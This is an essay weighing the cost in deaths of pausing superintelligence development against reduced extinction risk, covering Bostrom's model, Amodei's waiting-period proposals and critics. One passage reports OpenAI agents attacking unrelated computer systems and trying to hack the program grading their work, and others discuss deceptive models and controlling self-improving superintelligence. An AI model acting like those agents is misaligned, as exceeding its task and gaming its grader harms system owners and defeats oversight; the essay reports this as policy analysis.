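| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

In the same model, a long pause makes sense when people are both patient and unlikely to die soon. At a starting risk of 20 percent, even nearly ending natural death doesn't lengthen the pause unless people also become more patient. They still want the better life they expect after the launch, and after 1.3 years safety research is too slow to be worth the wait. More patience alone would also do little. With a 1.5 percent discount rate and the old death rate, the model gives pauses of 1.3 years at 20 percent risk, about 1.5 years at 50 percent and 6.3 years at 80 percent.

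Bostrom's 2.5 percent death rate is too high, so it exaggerates the effect of a breakthrough. With the actual rate of 0.76 percent and a 3 percent discount rate, the best pause at 50 percent risk is about six years even before the breakthrough, the same length the table gives for after it.

People could also decide to delay AGI for longer even before a treatment was available. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years. They might then put off AGI for 50 years to allow more time for safety research. Five years at the present risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it add up to the same risk as nine and a half years at the present level.

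Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly in the period just before a launch, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change then would more likely be for the worse, for example if specialized AI helped someone make deadlier biological weapons. He counts this risk as one more reason to keep pauses short.

His doubt is reasonable for a pause of a year or two, but it also applies to treatments designed by superintelligence. Those would need trials and factories too, though a superintelligence might speed both up. If trials take most of the time, researchers have good reason to start testing the best drugs that tools can find now. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough without superintelligence is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

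### The missing probability

DaystarEld, a commenter on Bostrom's paper, complained that it never estimates how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without superintelligence. Bostrom considers eight schedules for safety research and several discount rates, and he models testing under uncertainty, but he gives this possibility a few paragraphs and some tables of what would follow if it happened. DaystarEld argued that the main results, many of which favour an immediate launch, therefore assume that the probability of such a breakthrough is close to zero.

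A defender of the paper replied that Bostrom had covered the point by showing that lower death rates would lengthen the wait. DaystarEld answered that this doesn't tell us how likely death rates are to fall. DaystarEld is right, and the omission could matter a great deal for someone aged 30 or 40, because biologists would have several decades to succeed.

Bostrom's simplest comparison changes most when we add the missing probability that a person lives to receive anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence. If that probability were 10 percent, and recipients had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, overall life expectancy without a launch would be 176 years instead of 40. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 percent to 87 percent. If the probability were 50 percent, that risk would fall to 49 percent.

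In the model that lets people choose a date, the correction is just as easy to make. Let *b* be the yearly chance of a breakthrough that would give everyone the same long life without a launch. People should then launch once the risk is down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *b*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after the launch and *r* is the rate of safety progress, as before. The chance of a breakthrough has the same effect as faster safety research, because both give people who wait a better prospect of a long life.

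Suppose *b* is 2 percent, which means about a one-in-three chance of a breakthrough within 20 years. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this lowers Bostrom's threshold for launching only from 18.6 to 16 percent. If research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the threshold falls from 69 to 44 percent, or from 39 to 18 percent with the world's actual death rate. DaystarEld's objection is therefore strongest when safety research is slow, which is also when launching at once is most often the best choice in Bostrom's model.

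Nobody knows whether 2 percent a year is a sensible figure. No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, and Bostrom notes that progress has been slow. But the figure could rise as biology tools improve, and a pause that sent more researchers into the field would raise it further.

### Cryonics

Several readers thought Bostrom had overlooked cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. One pointed out that his argument for gambling on superintelligence works at least as well for cryonics. Someone who would accept a large chance that launching superintelligence kills them, in return for a small chance of centuries more life, should also accept a large chance that preservation fails, especially since a failed preservation harms nobody else.

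Another reader called it absurd to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk if a later superintelligence could probably revive people from preserved brains. On this view, people who die during a pause might still be revived, unless the launch eventually goes wrong and nobody is left to revive them. Anyone who counts on revival should therefore want the launch to be as safe as possible.

Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that existing technology preserves people well enough, and has done so for decades. But only a few hundred people are in storage worldwide, compared with more than 60 million who die each year, and being revived among strangers after a long absence doesn't appeal to everyone. At that level of use, cryonics can't noticeably reduce the deaths a pause would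 cause, however well it works.

Bostrom expects that people would take up longevity medicine more readily, though expensive treatments might not reach enough of them to change the world's death rate. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason to start any pause as late as possible, so that biologists have the best available tools during it. Aguirre would stop sooner, because each more capable general model that helps biologists also brings developers closer to the system he wants nobody to build.

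## Does faster progress argue for a pause or against one?

A month's delay would lead to more deaths if advanced AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years than if it could only speed research up a little. The earlier estimates for a year's delay work out at about 1.1 million deaths a month if AI doubled the pace of medical progress, and 3.4 to 4.7 million in the compressed century scenario. Opponents of a pause can argue that the reasons not to wait grow stronger as AI becomes more powerful.

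However, a month's delay can't lead to more deaths than occur in a month, about 5.2 million, so once AI could prevent nearly all of them, even faster progress wouldn't make waiting any worse. Faster progress would also make the delay smaller relative to the total benefit. A one-year pause would give up about a tenth of the gain if AI brought cures forward by 10 years, but only about a ninetieth if it brought them forward by 90. A catastrophe would lose all of the gain in either case.

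The abilities that would speed up medicine would also bring dangers sooner. Häggström notes that Amodei predicts the same "country of geniuses in a data center" in his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI and in a later one on its risks. An AI that could outthink every biologist could presumably also find weaknesses in computer networks or help someone plan a biological attack. The dangers might even arrive before the cures, because new drugs have to go through trials.

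Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research, which can make a pause more useful. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. If superintelligence is five years away, the risk will have fallen to 5.9 percent by launch, and a six-month pause just before then would remove another 0.3 percentage points. If superintelligence is four months away, the risk will still be 9.7 percent, and the same pause would remove 0.5 points. If AI could prevent every death, the pause would have to remove 0.38 points to break even for people alive today, so it would be worth it if progress were fast but not if it were slow.

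### Does AI speed up safety research too?

That example assumes safety research goes at the same speed however capable AI becomes. But if AI could do a century of biology in a decade, it might speed up safety research just as much. A fast approach to superintelligence could then include as much safety work as a slow one. Bostrom similarly predicts a burst of safety progress once researchers can use AGI to work on the problem.

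In a podcast interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He thinks people may have to rely on AI systems to find a solution while those systems are rapidly improving themselves. Without a slowdown, he saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the US government could exist within a year, so the systems might not have long to find one.

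Safety research could gain more from AI than medicine does, because many of its experiments run on computers in hours or days, without waiting for patients to recover. But its results are harder to check. A biologist can see whether an AI-designed antibiotic kills bacteria, while nobody can fully test a method for controlling superintelligence until a superintelligence exists. A model that is good at improving AI is also not always as good at making it safe. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194*, a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That is one model, and later ones may do better.

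If AI does speed up safety research, the best pause is shorter and leaves much less risk. Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 11 years, assuming the world's actual death rate and a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, the best wait would be a little over three years, the risk at launch would be below 1 percent instead of about 6 percent, and about a quarter as many people would die waiting.

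Both sides can use the idea that AI will help with safety research. With that help, much of the work might take three years, which is a good argument against pausing for 30. It is a poor argument against pausing for three, because each month of the pause would improve safety far more than a month's pause would now. AI will help only if developers use it for safety research without also using it to build more powerful AI as fast as they can.

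Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence that was still improving, and the company that built it could no longer slow down, even if it saw the system going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If disaster meant that everyone died, removing about a sixty-fifth of that risk would be enough to make a year's delay worth it for people alive today.

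### Amodei asks for slower progress

Amodei's two essays from the autumn of 2026 show that someone can accept the medical forecast and still want AI to slow down. In September he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also gave personal reasons to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

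Two developments had persuaded Amodei that AI was moving too fast. Since about the summer, progress had sped up sharply because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. A large group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

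Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late, though Amodei wants to slow down before AGI as well as after it.

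Amodei doesn't say in his essay how large the risk is or how much a delay would reduce it. To be worthwhile for people alive today, a two-year delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by up to 1.5 percentage points. If work done in those two years halved the risk, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the risk started above about 3 percent. Someone who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine can therefore accept his case for delay without thinking catastrophe is likely.

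At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned this into proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and let independent evaluators work on site. The government could block dangerous models. After training a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic would try a 14-day version without waiting for a law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it would also delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

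In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

AI's medical benefits don't explain why Amodei accepts pacing and rejects a pause. A one-year delay in cures leads to as many deaths whether a slowdown or a halt causes it. His concern about authoritarian states is a better reason, since a rival could overtake a company that stopped. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also says the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

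Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risk very small. Amodei says that building AI isn't like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build it. He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to make the danger very small, or that a few months would be enough to find out.

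### How long would the waits delay AI?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of making companies wait before using each major new AI model in their research. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each 60-day wait would slow a company by less than 60 days, because it could continue its research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. But the rule would apply to every major new model, so the delays would add up.

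The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Putting off the next training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

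The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also stresses that they are very uncertain. Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the waits by improving its models in smaller steps.

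Either way, as Gould and Bostock point out, these rules would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. In their results, each day a company waits after every new model delays superintelligence by a little over two days. If that held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months after each model.

### What each delay would cost

The table counts 170,000 deaths for each day of delay. This assumes that AI would prevent every death and that treatments would arrive late by the full length of the delay. The last column shows how far the risk of extinction would fall if it started at 20 percent and research cut it by a tenth each year.

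| Delay | Deaths, at most | Fall in risk needed to break even | Fall in risk from a 20% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 points | 0.08 points |
| 37 days (modelled effect of 14-day waits) | 6.3 million | 0.08 points | 0.21 points |
| 60 to 90 days | 10 to 15 million | 0.12 to 0.19 points | 0.34 to 0.51 points |
| 126 days (modelled effect of 60-day waits) | 21 million | 0.26 points | 0.71 points |
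| 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points | 13 points |

The true death toll is probably lower than 21 million, a figure that assumes AI would prevent every death. If AI instead delivered a compressed century of medical progress, the 126-day delay would lead to 14 to 19 million deaths. If AI only doubled the pace of progress, the delay would lead to about 4 million.

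Amodei's waiting period would also let medical researchers use each new model at once, because it restricts only research on more capable AI. They would lose time only because later models arrived late. If many good drugs were already waiting for trials, losing a few months of AI progress might hardly change when patients got them.

Short delays aren't much easier to justify than long ones. A two-week delay would lead to about a fiftieth as many deaths as a two-year delay, but it would also remove only about a fiftieth as much risk. Under the assumptions in the last column, every delay in the table benefits people alive today on balance. If the risk started at 5 percent instead of 20, none of them would. Someone who thinks a 14-day delay is worth the lives that might be lost therefore needs a separate reason to stop at 14 days. Amodei's reason seems to be competition from other companies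 and from China, not the number of patients who would die.

### Critics who want a longer delay

The AI Futures Project welcomes waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not believe people will know with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two, even with AI's help, and he calls the companies' plans for getting that help nebulous. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so a slowdown that long would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

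He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. This answers part of Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, because the pause would end if China refused to join. But the United States would have to give up some of its lead to find out whether China would agree, and the talks would have to be quick.

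Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when he should have stopped the car. The 14-day wait persuaded Häggström that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

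Häggström calculated that if there were six more generations of Anthropic's models before people lost control, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. He would normally be delighted to have three more months of life, but not when Anthropic could choose to stop altogether. The delay would be 84 days only if research stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay less than half as long if research continues on the previous model, which strengthens his complaint.

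He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei might well accept that principle, since he says Anthropic would stop if it thought safe AI was impossible, but he denies that Anthropic is on such a course. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the company's work is, and the death toll from disease plays little part in the dispute.

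Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to Amodei's strategy of leading carefully so that other companies follow, but he thinks they copy the leader's speed as well as its care. If so, some of the time Anthropic gains with its waiting period may only make up for time lost to its own progress.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Several involve bad timing. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it would help more. If campaigners warned of disaster and none came, people might ignore later warnings.

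Trying to enforce a pause creates other dangers. Work could move to less careful companies or hostile countries, and governments that signed an agreement could cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A system strong enough to catch cheating might make the world more authoritarian. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, that some campaigners could turn violent, and that AI companies could respond by sidelining safety researchers.

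One critic of his paper replied that many of these describe failed pauses, because campaigners do not want a pause in which other countries carry on or chips and algorithms keep improving. The critic added that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a worldwide dictatorship, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control.

The comparison with nuclear material is fair for now, but it would fail if dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers, which Bostrom also fears. Governments also have to choose a policy before they know whether it will work. If a two-year pause had a 50% chance of achieving nothing while still delaying cures, it would have to reduce risk by up to 3 percentage points when it worked, instead of 1.5, to be worth it for people alive today.

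### Would it ever end?

The possibility that matters most to patients is that a pause never ends. Bostrom suggests that a ban presented as short could become permanent in practice, or that politicians could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. People might likewise think "not today" each time a launch date came.

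On his assumptions about ageing, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent is very bad for people alive now. If launching superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, the average person can expect 1,120 more years if it is launched and 40 if it never is. Each 1 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore takes about 11 years off life expectancy, while a one-year delay at the world's actual death rate takes off about seven and a half. A three-year pause with no chance of becoming permanent would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points to be worth it. With a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, it would have to cut the risk by about 5.8 points. These figures would be lower if people could end ageing without superintelligence.

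If several companies or countries could launch superintelligence, Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide control over timing. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, because an agreement that could hold AI back for many years could also hold it back for too long. Bostrom thinks a pause is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement turns the public against superintelligence. He also suggests a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

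In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), the blogger wolajacy gives an economic reason to think a pause would last. Wolajacy argues that better chips advance AI slowly, while rising investment advances it quickly but depends on the mood of the markets. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and be hard to win back. Progress would then rely on better chips alone, and the pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. At 170,000 deaths a day, a 20-year winter could lead to as many as 1.2 billion deaths.

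The danger is real, but wolajacy probably overstates it. AI already earns companies a lot of money, so they would have strong reasons to resume when governments let them. Small slowdowns don't seem to frighten investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its waiting period, though a halt of several years would be a much harder test. Wolajacy's fear is also nearly the opposite of Bostrom's worry that chips and algorithms would improve so much during a pause that AI would leap forward afterwards. A given pause might cause either problem, but it is unlikely to cause both.

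In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) writes that a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, since people won't forget about superintelligence if it is as good as its supporters believe. She finds it odd to take enormous risks now out of fear that later generations might make the wrong choice. She considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

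History offers some support for both sides. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and within a year they had agreed on rules for resuming them. But US regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, even though no national law banned them. High costs were much of the reason. AI resembles gene-splicing in that many of the people who would have to stop are eager to start again, but it also resembles nuclear power in that much of the public is afraid of it.

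Grace's argument is more reassuring for humanity than for the people now alive. A 40-year pause would be short compared with humanity's future, and a later generation could still build superintelligence. But most of today's adults would be dead by the end of it, so even a temporary pause would deprive them of anything superintelligence might have given them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no end date, but in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that it would be a great tragedy if superintelligence never existed. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as quickly as possible before he decided that making it safe would take separate work. They say people should take the time to do the job properly rather than gamble now or give up the benefits for good. Bostrom notes that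 they seem to have a very long delay in mind, and that they suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the world through the transition.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths if the launch were safe. But they argue that it wouldn't be safe, and that superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people" whom its supporters hope to save. The strength of this argument depends on the risk. If a launch today had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would lead, on average, to about 3 million deaths that new medicine would have prevented, even if that medicine could prevent every death. If the chance were 20 percent, the figure would be about 50 million. They think disaster is nearly certain, so they can consistently treat the loss from delay as small, but their argument won't persuade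 anyone who thinks a launch would probably go well.

They also argue that sick people would have a better chance without superintelligence. They put their hopes in gene therapy, cancer vaccines and specialized AI. Like some of Bostrom's readers, they recommend brain preservation for people who would die before a cure arrived, and they write that it would give anyone seeking personal immortality better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

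For a young person with a slowly developing disease, these alternatives may well be better than a launch that would probably fail. They offer much less to someone with a year to live, who can't wait for a new drug to get through trials. Brain preservation is the only one of these alternatives that doesn't depend on the patient living until a treatment is ready, and nobody has yet revived a preserved person.
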